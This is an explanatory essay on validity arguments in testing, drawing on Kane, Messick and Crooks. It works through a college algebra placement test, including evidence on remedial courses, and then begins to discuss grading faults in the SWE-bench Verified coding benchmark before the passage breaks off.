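# Validity arguments: finding the weakest inference between a test score and the claim made from it

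## How a score becomes a claim

The statement "Model X scores 80% on a reasoning benchmark, so it reasons well" draws a conclusion from a result but leaves out most of the reasoning that connects them. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. A validity argument is a step-by-step evaluation of such reasoning, with the evidence for and against each step. The idea comes from educational measurement, the field that studies what schools, colleges and employers may conclude from test results, and it applies to any score used to draw a conclusion.

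Suppose the benchmark contains 500 problems and the model answers 400 of them correctly. Anyone who concludes from this that "it reasons well" assumes that the conditions of the run gave the model a fair chance to show its ability, that the answers were marked correctly, and that a plain average over the 500 problems is a sensible summary. They also assume that the model would do about as well on other problems of the same sort, that such problems represent the much wider range of tasks people call reasoning, and that the model produced its answers by reasoning rather than through memory or some quirk of the format. Finally, they have to judge how high a score counts as reasoning "well", and for what purpose.

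Test users make most of these assumptions without noticing. Chapelle and Voss, in *Introduction to Validity Argument in Language Testing and Assessment*, describe how people who rely on language tests take for granted that raters judged accurately, that another form of the test would have given a similar score, and that the score reflects the ability the test is named for.

### Two arguments about one score

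A construct is the attribute that a test's makers say it measures, such as algebra skill, honesty or coding ability. In the sentence about Model X, the construct is "reasoning". Nobody observes a construct directly. In *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment*, Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) treat constructs as variables that assessors propose because they help to organise thinking about students. Theorists dispute whether a construct must also be a real cause of test performance.

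The interpretation/use argument is the stated chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from test performance to a claim or decision. The validity argument is the evaluation of that chain. Michael Kane, the main architect of the approach, drew this distinction in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), where he called the chain the "interpretive argument" and described the validity argument as a meta-argument, an argument about whether to believe another one. He expected doubtful assumptions, especially unstated ones, to cause trouble more often than faulty logic. He therefore insisted on stating the chain first, because otherwise a critic has nothing definite to check and a defender can collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. Kane expected the evaluation to yield a degree of plausibility rather than a yes or no, and a new challenge can always reopen it.

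"Valid test" is therefore a loose expression. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* placed validity in the meaning of the scores, since scores depend on who responds and in what setting as well as on the questions. Kane gives the example of a test made of short passages followed by questions. Its scores can be interpreted as skill at answering questions about passages, as reading comprehension more broadly, as a sign of verbal aptitude, or as a sign of intelligence. The questions and marks are the same, but each interpretation needs its own argument, and ample evidence for the narrowest may give the broadest very little support. Kane thought the narrowest interpretation was likely to be the most solid and perhaps the least interesting.

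Kane later turned this into a general rule. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he wrote that more ambitious claims require more support, and that they also tend to be more useful, which explains why people keep making them. "Model X solved 400 of these 500 problems" requires little more than correct marking. "Model X solves about four in five problems of this type" also requires evidence about how the benchmark's makers chose the problems. "Model X reasons well" requires all of that and a theory of what it takes to solve the problems. We therefore can't judge whether a benchmark is valid until we know what someone wants to conclude from it.

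### The parts of a single inference

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of an everyday argument. Mislevy and colleagues use his terms to analyze one inference about a student named Sue. The data is her essay on Hamlet, in which she uses three incidents to illustrate his indecisiveness. The claim is that Sue can use specifics to illustrate a description of a fictional character. A warrant is a general rule that justifies the step from data to claim. In this example, the warrant is that students who know how to use writing techniques will do so when an assignment calls for them. The warrant needs backing, which is a reason to believe it. Here, the backing is that teachers have found over three terms that what students showed in long interviews about technique matched what they did in their essays.

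The next part of the argument is the rebuttal, a circumstance in which the claim fails even though the data are correct. For example, Sue may not have written the essay. A close resemblance to the character description in a commercial study guide would be evidence that she didn't.

The warrant does not apply to Sue, but students in general may still show what they know in their essays. Mislevy and colleagues conclude that anyone who applies one argument to many test takers must both support the common argument and detect the individuals for whom it does not hold. Researchers who use benchmarks have the same two duties, because they apply one argument to every model on a leaderboard. The argument does not hold for a model whose developer trained it on the published solutions, just as it does not hold for Sue because of the study guide.

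The scheme works on any step in the reasoning about Model X, such as the step from the 500 problems to other problems of the same kind. The data are the 400 correct answers. The claim is that the model would solve about 80% of all such problems under the same conditions. The warrant is the sampling rule that the share correct in a sample comes close to the share correct in the whole collection, provided the sample is as good as random. Part of the backing is mathematical. For a proportion p measured on n independent problems, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.8 percentage points when p = 0.8 and n = 500. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. With only 50 problems, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and the interval would extend about 11 points either way.

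The rest of the backing is a record of how the problems were chosen, and the rebuttals concern that choice. If the 500 problems are variations on twenty templates, they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. If the solutions were in the model's training data, its success on these problems is a poor guide to its success on new ones, however large n is. The interval measures only random sampling error, so a narrow interval is not evidence against other kinds of error.

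### Seven links

A link is an inference of this kind together with the assumptions it needs. In *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996) described educational assessment as a chain of eight linked stages and listed typical threats to each, reasoning that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The seven links below are their eight stages with two merged.

The *administration link* is the assumption that testing conditions let the performance show what it is meant to show. It fails when a student cannot read the instructions for a mathematics task she could otherwise have done, or when a time limit stops a model partway to a solution. It also fails when unfair help, such as coaching on the specific tasks, makes performance too high for the purpose, or when anxiety or low motivation makes it too low.

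The *scoring link* connects a performance to its mark. A wrong answer key breaks it, and so does a marking scheme that rewards what is easy to rate. Crooks and colleagues give the example of reading aloud, where accuracy, self-correction, fluency and expression may all matter. If the marker counts only accuracy, the mark does not support a claim about skill in oral reading. Trying to make markers agree can cause this problem, because they agree most easily on the narrowest criteria.

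The *aggregation link* leads from marks on single tasks to one overall number. It breaks when the tasks are so different that the total describes none of them, or when the weights do not match what people take the total to mean. Crooks and colleagues cite a study of three school science investigations, on the absorbency of paper towels, the living conditions sow bugs prefer, and electrical components hidden in boxes. Success on one was only weakly related to success on another, and they doubted that a single "science" score was a good way to report such results.

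The *generalization link* is the inference from performance on the sampled tasks to performance on all tasks of the same kind under the same conditions. Crooks and colleagues call this larger set of tasks the assessed domain. The inference fails when there are too few tasks, or when results vary widely with the day, the marker or the wording.

The *extrapolation link* goes further, from test-like tasks to the target domain, which is the wider range of tasks or settings the claim is about. It breaks when the test omits whole regions of that domain in which performance would be different. Extrapolation involves a different kind of error from generalization. One can treat a test as a random sample from its assessed domain, so adding tasks increases precision. But the same test is often a systematically biased sample from the target domain, because some kinds of task could never have been included.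 A thousand more multiple-choice questions will not show how students handle open-ended ones. Strengthening generalization can also weaken extrapolation, since stricter standardisation of tasks and conditions makes scores more repeatable but widens the gap between the assessed domain and the target domain. Kane warned that no sharp line separates the two links, and in practice the boundary depends on how widely one defines "tasks of the same kind".

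The *construct link* is the step from performance to the attribute named on the label, and it fails when something other than that attribute explains the scores. People can easily take this step without noticing. Crooks and colleagues compare two remarks about a student with strong laboratory reports and tests. Saying that she performed very well stays close to the evidence, while calling her "good at science" attributes an ability to her. Claims that go further beyond the evidence need more support. For example, one kind of test counts the unusual uses a person suggests for common objects, and many researchers have disputed that this count measures creativity.

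The *decision link* connects the interpreted score to an action, and it includes values and consequences. It breaks when the pass mark is in the wrong place, or when the action does more harm than good even though people interpret the score correctly.

Other writers divide the same reasoning into fewer steps. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, presents Kane's framework as four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications. The last covers the decision.

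| Link | Kane's four inferences | Stages in Crooks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Scoring, as an assumption behind it | Administration |
| Scoring | Scoring | Scoring |
| Aggregation | Scoring | Aggregation |
| Generalization | Generalization | Generalization |
| Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Construct | None of its own; a "theory-based inference" in Kane's 1990 list | Evaluation |
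| Decision | Decision (implications) | Decision and impact |

The match is inexact in places. The "evaluation" stage covers the construct link, but also people misreading a score report or letting a student's reputation influence their judgement. "Impact" means the effects of the whole process on students and others, and Crooks and colleagues describe it as overlapping with the decision stage. They keep so many stages apart because a model that merges extrapolation, evaluation and decision makes it hard to see that a user has taken three separate steps: from tasks to other tasks, from tasks to an attribute, and from an attribute to an action.

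How much each link matters depends on the assessment's purpose. A teacher who wants to tell a pupil what went wrong in one piece of work hardly uses aggregation, generalization or extrapolation. Those three links are crucial for a multiple-choice examination that reports overall achievement at the end of a science course, while the scoring link requires little more than a correct answer key.

### Too narrow and too broad

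Messick described two kinds of mismatch between a score and its label. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of what the label names. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the label names. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment. For example, a reasoning benchmark made entirely of word puzzles could omit most of what people mean by reasoning and also reward a large vocabulary.

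Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers who know the subject. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, arises when the format of a question gives the answer away, or when some readers already know the passage in a comprehension test well. Those readers' scores overstate their comprehension, even though their answers are correct.

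Each of these faults can weaken more than one link. Crooks and colleagues treat underrepresentation as a threat to extrapolation, because the missing parts belong to the target domain, but the same gap also undermines the label, which weakens the construct link. Irrelevant variance may enter at administration, through unreadable instructions, or at scoring, through a history marker who penalises spelling errors. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set out in its 1989 standards. People who disagree about whether a benchmark's scores include irrelevant variance may therefore disagree about what the benchmark's name means.

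### Where the theory came from

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validation in a 1955 paper. They held that testers need it whenever a test is used to measure an attribute that has no operational definition, meaning that no fixed measurement procedure defines it. Over the following decades, testers began to speak of three separate validities. Content validity concerned whether the questions covered the subject, criterion validity whether scores agreed with some outside measure, and construct validity what the score meant. Messick objected that testers treated the three as substitutes and could settle for whichever was convenient. In 1989 he defined validity as a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "adequacy and appropriateness" of inferences and actions based on scores.

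Cronbach had meanwhile turned to programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work. The researcher Ernest House had described such evaluation as argument that persuades without proving. In 1988 Cronbach invited his colleagues to speak of "validity argument" instead of "validation research". Kane took up the phrase to fill a gap he saw in existing guidance. The profession's rulebook called for several kinds of evidence and explained how to collect them, but gave little help in choosing among them. By Kane's count, 16 of the 25 standards in its chapter on validity concerned correlations with outside criteria. He proposed using the stated interpretation to decide which evidence to look for. A 1992 journal article and a 2006 handbook chapter brought the approach to a wide readership. In the 2013 article Kane replaced "interpretive argument" with "interpretation/use argument",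 a name that gives the use of a score equal importance with its meaning.

That rulebook is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). *History of the Standards* lists joint editions from 1966, 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores for proposed uses. The three bodies have offered it free since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. It is still the latest published edition. In June 2024, the three bodies appointed a committee to revise it, as AERA announced in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), and AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments on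 the revision in 2026.

Researchers have never fully agreed on the definition of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the consensus definition as progress because it joins interpretation and use in one idea. The disagreement matters less once the construct and decision links are separate, because an evaluator can then find an interpretation sound and its use indefensible. Kane allows for this, since he holds that evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use that builds on it, and that rejecting a use need not undermine the interpretation. Messick had earlier made a related distinction between harm caused by a flaw in the test, such as irrelevant reading demands, which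 is a measurement problem, and harm that follows from an accurate score, which is a problem of social policy.

The framework reached tests of language models fairly late. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, noted that language testers and medical examiners already used validity arguments, while researchers studying machine language understanding did not. They proposed six inferences, each with a warrant and backing in Toulmin's sense, and a checklist of 16 questions. In their scheme, "evaluation" means the design of scores and test items, and "explanation" is close to the construct link.

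Sugawara and Tsugita's worked example was SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of questions that crowdworkers had written about Wikipedia articles. Its creators had labelled the reasoning in 100 of the questions, but Sugawara and Tsugita suspected that kinds of reasoning known from research on reading, such as temporal and causal reasoning, were missing. SQuAD's metric counted the words a system's answer shared with a reference answer, so it gave only a one-dimensional view of performance. When other researchers inserted a distracting sentence into the passages, systems that had answered correctly began to fail, which suggests that something other than comprehension had contributed to their scores.

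Another team wrote similar questions about newspaper articles and product reviews, and average scores fell sharply across many systems. Sugawara and Tsugita discuss that result under generalization. In the seven-link division it falls under extrapolation, because product reviews are not the kind of text SQuAD sampled. The drop is evidence against a claim that the systems could read in general, but not against a claim about questions on Wikipedia articles.

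## An algebra placement test: how the weakest link is found

Colleges often use a short test to decide which mathematics course a new student should take first. Kane used one as his worked example in 1990. His imaginary college offers calculus as the regular first course and remedial algebra for students who are not ready for it. Every new student takes an algebra test. Those who score at or above a cutoff enter calculus, and the rest enter the remedial course.

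Kane wrote out three assumptions behind this arrangement:

1. Calculus requires some skill in algebra, so students who lack that skill are likely to have great difficulty.
2. The test measures the algebra that the calculus course requires, gives reasonably consistent scores, and has no large source of systematic error.
3. The cutoff is in the right place, so that students at or above it have enough algebra to succeed in calculus and students below it lack some or all of what they need.

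If all three are true, the college can tell which students are ready for calculus, but not whether sending the others to the remedial course helps them.

### The assumptions nobody wrote down

Kane then listed two assumptions his sketch had left out. One is that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who complete it then have a better chance in calculus. The other is that students who passed the test would gain little from the remedial course, since otherwise the college is withholding something useful from them. Kane considered both assumptions essential to the logic, though people often leave them unstated. Both concern what psychologists call an aptitude-treatment interaction, in which the effect of a treatment depends on the person's starting level.

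More fundamentally, the college also assumes that sorting students is better than redesigning the calculus course so that its pace suits everyone, and that reducing calculus failures justifies the expense of a second course and a testing programme.

Much depends on the remedial course, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 students take the test, and 600 score above the cutoff and 400 below. If they all went straight into calculus, 80% of the higher group and 30% of the lower group would pass, which makes 480 + 120 = 600 passes. The test is a good predictor. Now suppose the college sends the lower group to the remedial course first, and their pass rate in calculus rises to 32%. The total becomes 480 + 128 = 608, so 400 students have taken an extra course to produce eight more passes. If 25 of them give up before they reach calculus, the remaining 375 produce 120 passes, the same number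 as without the remedial course.

The same predictive test could belong to a college where placement works well, or to one where everybody should take the remedial course:

| Invented case | Below the cutoff: straight in → after remedial course | Above the cutoff: straight in → after remedial course | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective course | 30% → 32% | 80% → 80% | Placement achieves almost nothing |
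| Course that helps those who need it | 30% → 60% | 80% → 81% | Placement is worthwhile |
| Course that helps everyone equally | 30% → 45% | 80% → 95% | There is a case for teaching it to all, and little for the test |

Admitting all the students to calculus and comparing their test scores with their results would give 80% and 30% in every row. The case for placement depends on how much each group gains from the remedial course, and no amount of data on how well scores predict calculus results will show those gains.

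Kane thought the need for algebra hardly required study, because most calculus problems are hard even to write down without algebraic notation. He recommended looking closely at the cutoff. He thought evidence that students above it generally succeed in calculus, while students below it tend not to, would help to justify it. This evidence is reasonable support for the cutoff, but a college with the ineffective course would have it too, and its placement system would still be nearly useless.

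The conclusion about readiness also depends on the conclusion about algebra, but not the reverse. If the algebra questions contain so much text that poor readers fail them, that undermines both conclusions. If low scorers instead do well in calculus because the instructor teaches the necessary algebra along the way, the score is a poor guide to readiness but may still be a sound measure of algebra.

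### What happened in real colleges

How much evidence a cutoff needs depends on what the college uses it for. Crooks and colleagues argue that if there are more applicants than places, the cutoff only has to ration the places, so a substantial correlation between scores and later performance is enough. If there is room for everyone, an evaluator must also ask how many of the admitted students will fail and how many of the rejected students would have succeeded.

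American community colleges, which admit almost anyone with a high school diploma, have faced this more demanding question on a large scale. *Improving the Targeting of Treatment* (Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield, 2012) put the national cost of remedial courses at nearly $7 billion a year. Two commercial tests, ACCUPLACER and COMPASS, dominated the market at the time. Students took less than half an hour on average to complete each component, and a COMPASS algebra score could be based on as few as eight questions.

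The three economists obtained records for tens of thousands of students in two community college systems, one urban and one statewide. Among students who had gone straight into college-level courses, they estimated how grades in those courses related to test scores, high school records and personal background. They used this model to predict how every tested student would have done in a college-level course. They counted two kinds of severe error: sending students to a remedial course when they would have earned a B or better in the college-level course, and admitting students to the college-level course when they would fail it.

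By this measure, the colleges severely misplaced about one in four students who took the mathematics test and about one in three who took the English tests. Sending capable students to remedial courses was much more common than the opposite error. In the city system, 76% of mathematics test takers scored low enough to be placed in remedial courses, and nearly a quarter of those probably did not need them. The researchers suggest that colleges tolerated this partly because they can easily count the students who fail a college-level course, but can only estimate statistically how many students in remedial courses would have passed one.

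When the researchers simulated placement by high school record instead, holding the number of remedial students constant, severe errors fell by 12% to 30% in every sample except mathematics in the city system, where the improvement was slight. The change would also have reduced the share of Black students in the city's college-level English courses from 31% to 15% and raised the share of Asian students from 8% to 23%. A college choosing between the two methods therefore has to weigh values as well as accuracy.

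These estimates also depend on a doubtful inference, because the researchers built the model from students who had scored well enough to enter college-level courses, then applied it to students who had scored lower. To address this, they repeated the analysis without the very low scorers, who made up between a quarter and a half of test takers, and found the same pattern. They also noted that the COMPASS algebra module was imprecise near the cutoff. Its standard error was 8 points, so a score of 30, the city system's latest cutoff, was not reliably different from 15, the lowest possible score.

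Even if a college corrected every placement error, it would still need a remedial course that worked. Several researchers have tested whether remedial courses work by comparing students who scored just below a cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike apart from their placement, so the placement probably caused any later difference between them. Scott-Clayton and colleagues summarise the results as mostly zero or negative. In Texas, for example, Martorell and McFarlin examined the records of more than 250,000 students and found that those just below the cutoff were less likely to stay in college and earned fewer credits, but found no effect on degrees or earnings.

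The evidence is mixed. Bettinger and Long found that Ohio students whose nearest college had a stricter cutoff, which made them more likely to enter remediation, were also more likely to finish a bachelor's degree in four years. Some studies have found benefits for very weak students who took a more intensive remedial course. In *Development, Discouragement, or Diversion*, Scott-Clayton and Rodríguez propose that remediation might build students' skills, discourage them, or merely divert them from college-level work. Kane's example requires the skill-building account to be true.

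The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023), which followed nearly 13,000 students at seven State University of New York community colleges. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the students to the existing system, which relied on test scores. For the other half, an algorithm combined test scores with high school grades and other information to predict success in the college-level course. Faculty at each college set the minimum predicted chance of success.

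Across the whole sample, the long-term effects were small. After nine terms, students in the algorithm group were about 2 percentage points more likely to have completed a college-level English course, and there was no significant difference in mathematics. But the two methods agreed about many students, so their placement could not have changed. Because the researchers knew what both methods would recommend for every student, they could look separately at the cases where the methods disagreed and random assignment determined which recommendation the college followed.

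| Students on whom the methods disagreed | Took a college-level course within nine terms, after a college-level placement | The same, after a remedial placement | Advantage of a college-level placement in completing the course with a C or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, algorithm recommended college level | 69% | 54% | 8 points |
| English, algorithm recommended college level | 78% | 64% | 7 points |
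| Mathematics, test recommended college level | 78% | 62% | 5 points |
| English, test recommended college level | 83% | 71% | 7 points |

The most telling results come from students who passed the test but whose predicted chances of success were below their college's minimum, so the algorithm would have sent them to remediation. If better prediction were enough to make placement work, these students should have benefited from starting in a remedial course, but they did worse when they started there. *Evaluation of Alternative Placement Systems and Student Outcomes*, by the Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness (CAPR), which ran the trial, attributes the gains to wider access to college-level courses rather than to more accurate placement.

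So the weakest inference was the decision link, from "this student is less likely to pass" to "this student should take the remedial course first". A more accurate test would not have fixed it. However, the trial does not show whether the remedial course helped the 46% of the algorithm group's mathematics test takers whom both methods sent to remediation, because it never varied the placement of such students. The colleges also taught remediation as a separate course that students had to complete first. Many colleges now let students take the college-level course alongside a support class, which may work differently.

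### The procedure

The search for a doubtful assumption has seven steps, which combine Kane's six-step process with the audit that Crooks and colleagues describe.

1. State the claim. "The placement test works" gives a critic nothing to check. "Students below the cutoff are more likely to pass calculus if they take remedial algebra first" does.
2. List the links. For an existing test, Crooks and colleagues start with administration and follow the chain forward. People who are designing a new test should work backwards from its purpose, because the intended decision determines what the test has to measure.
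3. Write down the assumptions of each link, including those that everyone involved accepts. Kane thought that outside critics were particularly good at finding hidden ones.
4. Name a rival explanation that would defeat each assumption. Perhaps students who pass calculus after the remedial course would have passed anyway, because the calculus instructor reviews the algebra in the first weeks.
5. Choose a test that could show the rival to be true. Pass rates among students who took the remedial course cannot do this, since nobody knows how the same students would have done without it. Random assignment can.
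6. Study the most doubtful assumption first. An assumption may be doubtful because existing evidence counts against it, because a good alternative is available, because a critic has raised a specific objection, or because nobody has any evidence at all. More support for something already highly plausible adds little.
7. Narrow the claim, or change the test. Kane imagines that the college also uses its algebra test to place students in science courses, and that the scores turn out not to predict success there. The college can drop that use without weakening the argument about mathematics.

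Kane divided the work into a formative and a summative stage, terms he borrowed from programme evaluation. In the formative stage, evaluators develop the argument and make an initial case for it, mostly by analysis. For the placement test, they might record which algebraic techniques the calculus course uses. This turns the vague assumption that students need "algebra" into a claim about particular skills, and also provides evidence for that claim. In the summative stage, evaluators take a reasonably well-developed argument and subject it to empirical tests that it could fail. Kane compared the two stages to conjecture and refutation in Karl Popper's philosophy of science. He did not intend them as a strict sequence, and a bad result in the summative stage may require evaluators to start again.

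The table below lists typical threats to each of the seven links, taken from Crooks and colleagues, who offered them as illustrations and warned against using them as a checklist. They recommended questioning students about administration and impact, using statistical analysis for many problems of scoring, aggregation and generalization, and using conceptual analysis and professional judgement for the rest. The last column gives examples of these methods and adds a few experiments.

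| Link | Typical threats | A test that could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Low motivation, anxiety, unclear instructions, unfair help | Interview test takers; repeat the test with more time or with instructions read aloud |
| Scoring | Wrong answer key, criteria that miss important qualities, inconsistent markers | Have two people mark the same sample separately; compare detailed marks with an overall judgement |
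| Aggregation | Tasks too diverse, weights that do not match their importance | Check how results on different tasks correlate; recalculate the ranking with other weights |
| Generalization | Too few tasks, conditions that vary too much | Give similar tasks on another day and compare the scores |
| Extrapolation | Conditions too restricted, parts of the target domain missing | Give the same people tasks in the missing formats and topics |
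| Construct | Unsupported claim about an attribute, biased reading of a score | Ask people to think aloud as they answer; change an irrelevant feature, such as the amount of text |
| Decision | Cutoff too high or too low, no benefit from the action, serious harm | Compare outcomes after random assignment, or on either side of the cutoff |

Such tests can reveal problems that nobody would notice by reading the questions. In *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, Lane describes how she and her colleagues compared students who were given different amounts of time on a mathematics assessment. Students with more time tended to do better on two of the questions. On one of these, many students had used trial and error, which was acceptable but possibly slow, so a low score could reflect a lack of time rather than weak mathematics. Lane also reports a study of state tests in Kansas, in which the length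 of an answer influenced teachers' marks in reading even though length was not a marking criterion.

Each check brings new assumptions. A trial of the remedial course, for instance, relies on accurate college records, and someone could demand a study of those. Kane answers that scientists treat most such assumptions as background knowledge. A psychologist who measures reaction times with an electronic timer may wonder whether that timer is faulty, but does not re-examine the physics of its circuits. An evaluator needs a specific reason to treat a background assumption as doubtful.

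### Why the weakest link comes first

Kane wrote that an argument is "no stronger than its weakest links". Crooks and colleagues concluded that people gain nothing by making some links especially strong unless they can also strengthen the weakest. They thought people were constantly tempted to work on the stronger links anyway, because some threats are easy to study with statistics and others are not. A test publisher can estimate how consistent algebra scores are from test data alone, but finding out whether remedial courses help requires following students for years. Even a perfectly consistent algebra test would not improve an ineffective remedial course.

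Strengthening the wrong link can also weaken another. Suppose the college wants more consistent scores and replaces its mixed algebra paper with short multiple-choice questions on factoring, under a strict time limit. Scores will probably become more repeatable, which strengthens the generalization link. But the test now samples only quick factoring, while calculus students must set up long problems and find their own mistakes, so the extrapolation link is harder to justify. Crooks and colleagues list several ways of raising consistency that carry this risk, including narrowing the content, narrowing the range of formats, and making the marking criteria more uniform. Conversely, Lane points out that tasks close to real work tend to take a long time, so a test can include only a few of them, which weakens generalization.

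A little probability makes the principle more exact. Suppose the case for placement needs five assumptions, and an evaluator gives each a probability of being true:

- Calculus requires algebra: 0.95.
- The test measures the right algebra: 0.9.
- The cutoff is in the right place: 0.9.
- The remedial course works: 0.6.
- Students who pass the test would gain little from the remedial course: 0.9.

The probability that all five assumptions are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, so it is at most 0.6. It reaches 0.6 only if the other four are true whenever the remedial course works. The chances of failure add up to 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.75, so the probability that nothing fails is at least 0.25, which is its value if no two failures ever coincide. If the assumptions are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.42.

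Suppose the college has money for one project. It could gather more evidence that calculus requires algebra, raising 0.95 to 0.99. The product would rise from 0.42 to 0.43, and the upper limit would stay at 0.6. Or it could improve the remedial course and collect evidence that raises 0.6 to 0.8. The product would rise to 0.55 and the upper limit to 0.8. The second project gains more partly because the weakest assumption has more room for improvement. But even an equal improvement of 0.04 would raise the product more if it were made to the weakest assumption, bringing the product to about 0.44.

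The argument as a whole can be much weaker than its weakest link, which sets only the maximum strength. If five independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five hold is only 0.59, even though none of them looks like a problem.

These figures are illustrations. Evaluators rarely have probabilities for their assumptions, and a number such as 0.6 for "the remedial course works" would usually be a guess. The assumptions are also unlikely to be independent, since a college that neglects its remedial teaching may have chosen its cutoff carelessly too. The arithmetic helps evaluators decide what to study next, but the result is not a measurement of the test's validity.

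Probabilities should also be multiplied only across assumptions that must all be true, not across separate lines of evidence for a single assumption. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the remedial course works, and a favourable study raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. A second favourable study of equal strength, with no shared source of error, would raise them to nine to one, or 90%. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.75 would give 0.56, as if the second study had lowered the probability that the course works. In the real case, the comparisons near the cutoff and the New York trial both bear on whether remediation helps, and the comparisons would still count if someone found a flaw in the trial.

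### Two objections

Critics can object that developers will test whatever is easy or likely to come out in their favour. Kane had a similar worry about existing practice. He wrote that, in the worst case, people treat one easy kind of evidence as a complete answer.

Scott-Clayton and colleagues report that publishers of the two main placement tests supported them with estimates that 60% to 80% of placements were accurate. Related papers by the same researchers reported accuracy in that range when they defined success as a B or better, but only 36% to 50% when they defined it as passing. The publishers advised colleges not to place students by test score alone. But even if the tests predicted grades with 80% accuracy, that would not show whether remediation helped anyone.

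Kane's defenders can reply that a written argument makes such a gap visible. Once "the remedial course improves students' chances" is on the list, anyone can see that a table of correlations does not address it. Evaluators can also reasonably favour the test at first. According to the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), Kane allowed them a "confirmationist stance" early on, when the evidence consists mainly of design documents and trials of questions, but they have to become critics as the testing programme matures.

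This reply only partly succeeds, because the developer usually writes the list of assumptions too. Kane's three explicit assumptions look complete until someone asks about the remedial course, and a college proud of its course might never ask. The method therefore works best when people with no stake in the result can add assumptions and see the evidence. The Center for Assessment similarly recommends that people with different interests take part in the overall judgement and that test companies stop keeping validity evidence behind a "proprietary wall".

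The other objection is that the method has no rule for when the evidence is sufficient. Kane conceded this, writing that checking can go on forever and that at some point people decide the argument is good enough for the present. The Center for Assessment thinks modern validity theory hinders practice most by its lack of guidance on how to combine evidence into an overall judgement. One remedy it offers is a scorecard that summarises the evidence for each part of the argument. A scorecard can help, provided nobody averages the entries, because six strong ratings do not make up for one necessary assumption that has failed.

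Colleges have to place students every autumn, even when the research is incomplete. Kane's approach at least shows whether the most serious doubts have become smaller. An evaluator can also ask how much harm a false assumption would do, and whether any realistic study could change how students are placed. Another study of whether calculus requires algebra would not change placement. A trial for students whom both the test and the algorithm would send to remediation would be more useful, because it would examine an assumption that could do much harm if false, and the results could change the first course of nearly half the mathematics test takers in colleges like those in New York.

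## SWE-bench Verified: when correct answers are marked wrong

Much of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI systems that write software, comes from the marking. In the algebra example, marking was the easy part and the decision was the weakest step.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether software behaves as expected. The first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after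 it. The second group passed both before and after, so it shows whether the patch has broken something else. The model isn't shown the tests, and it solves the problem only if its patch passes all of them. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

OpenAI found that many of these problems were unfair because some tests rejected correct patches and some issues were too vague to show what the tests would require. In 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench employed 93 software developers to look for such faults. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI released a set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks without help counted towards one of the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. AI companies soon routinely quoted the score when they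 released new models.

### From passing tests to software engineering

People often take a high score to mean that a model can do software engineering. Written out, that argument has seven links:

1. Administration: the software environment worked, and the issue told the model what it needed to know.
2. Scoring: a patch passes the tests if it resolves the issue, and fails if it doesn't.
3. Aggregation: it makes sense to count all 500 problems equally, whether the fix takes one line or fifty.
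4. Generalization: the model would do about as well on similar issues that it has never seen.
5. Extrapolation: it would also do well in other projects and languages, and by the standards that working developers apply.
6. Construct: it succeeds through skill in software engineering, and not through memory or luck.
7. Decision: the score is high enough for some purpose, such as giving the model real work.

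The first two links are hard to separate here. When a test requires something the issue never mentioned, the fault could be in the instructions or in the scoring. It seems to fit better under scoring, because the patch does what the issue asked and still gets no credit.

### Correct patches that fail

In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the remaining problems were too hard for the models or the problems themselves were faulty. To find out, OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible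 to solve.

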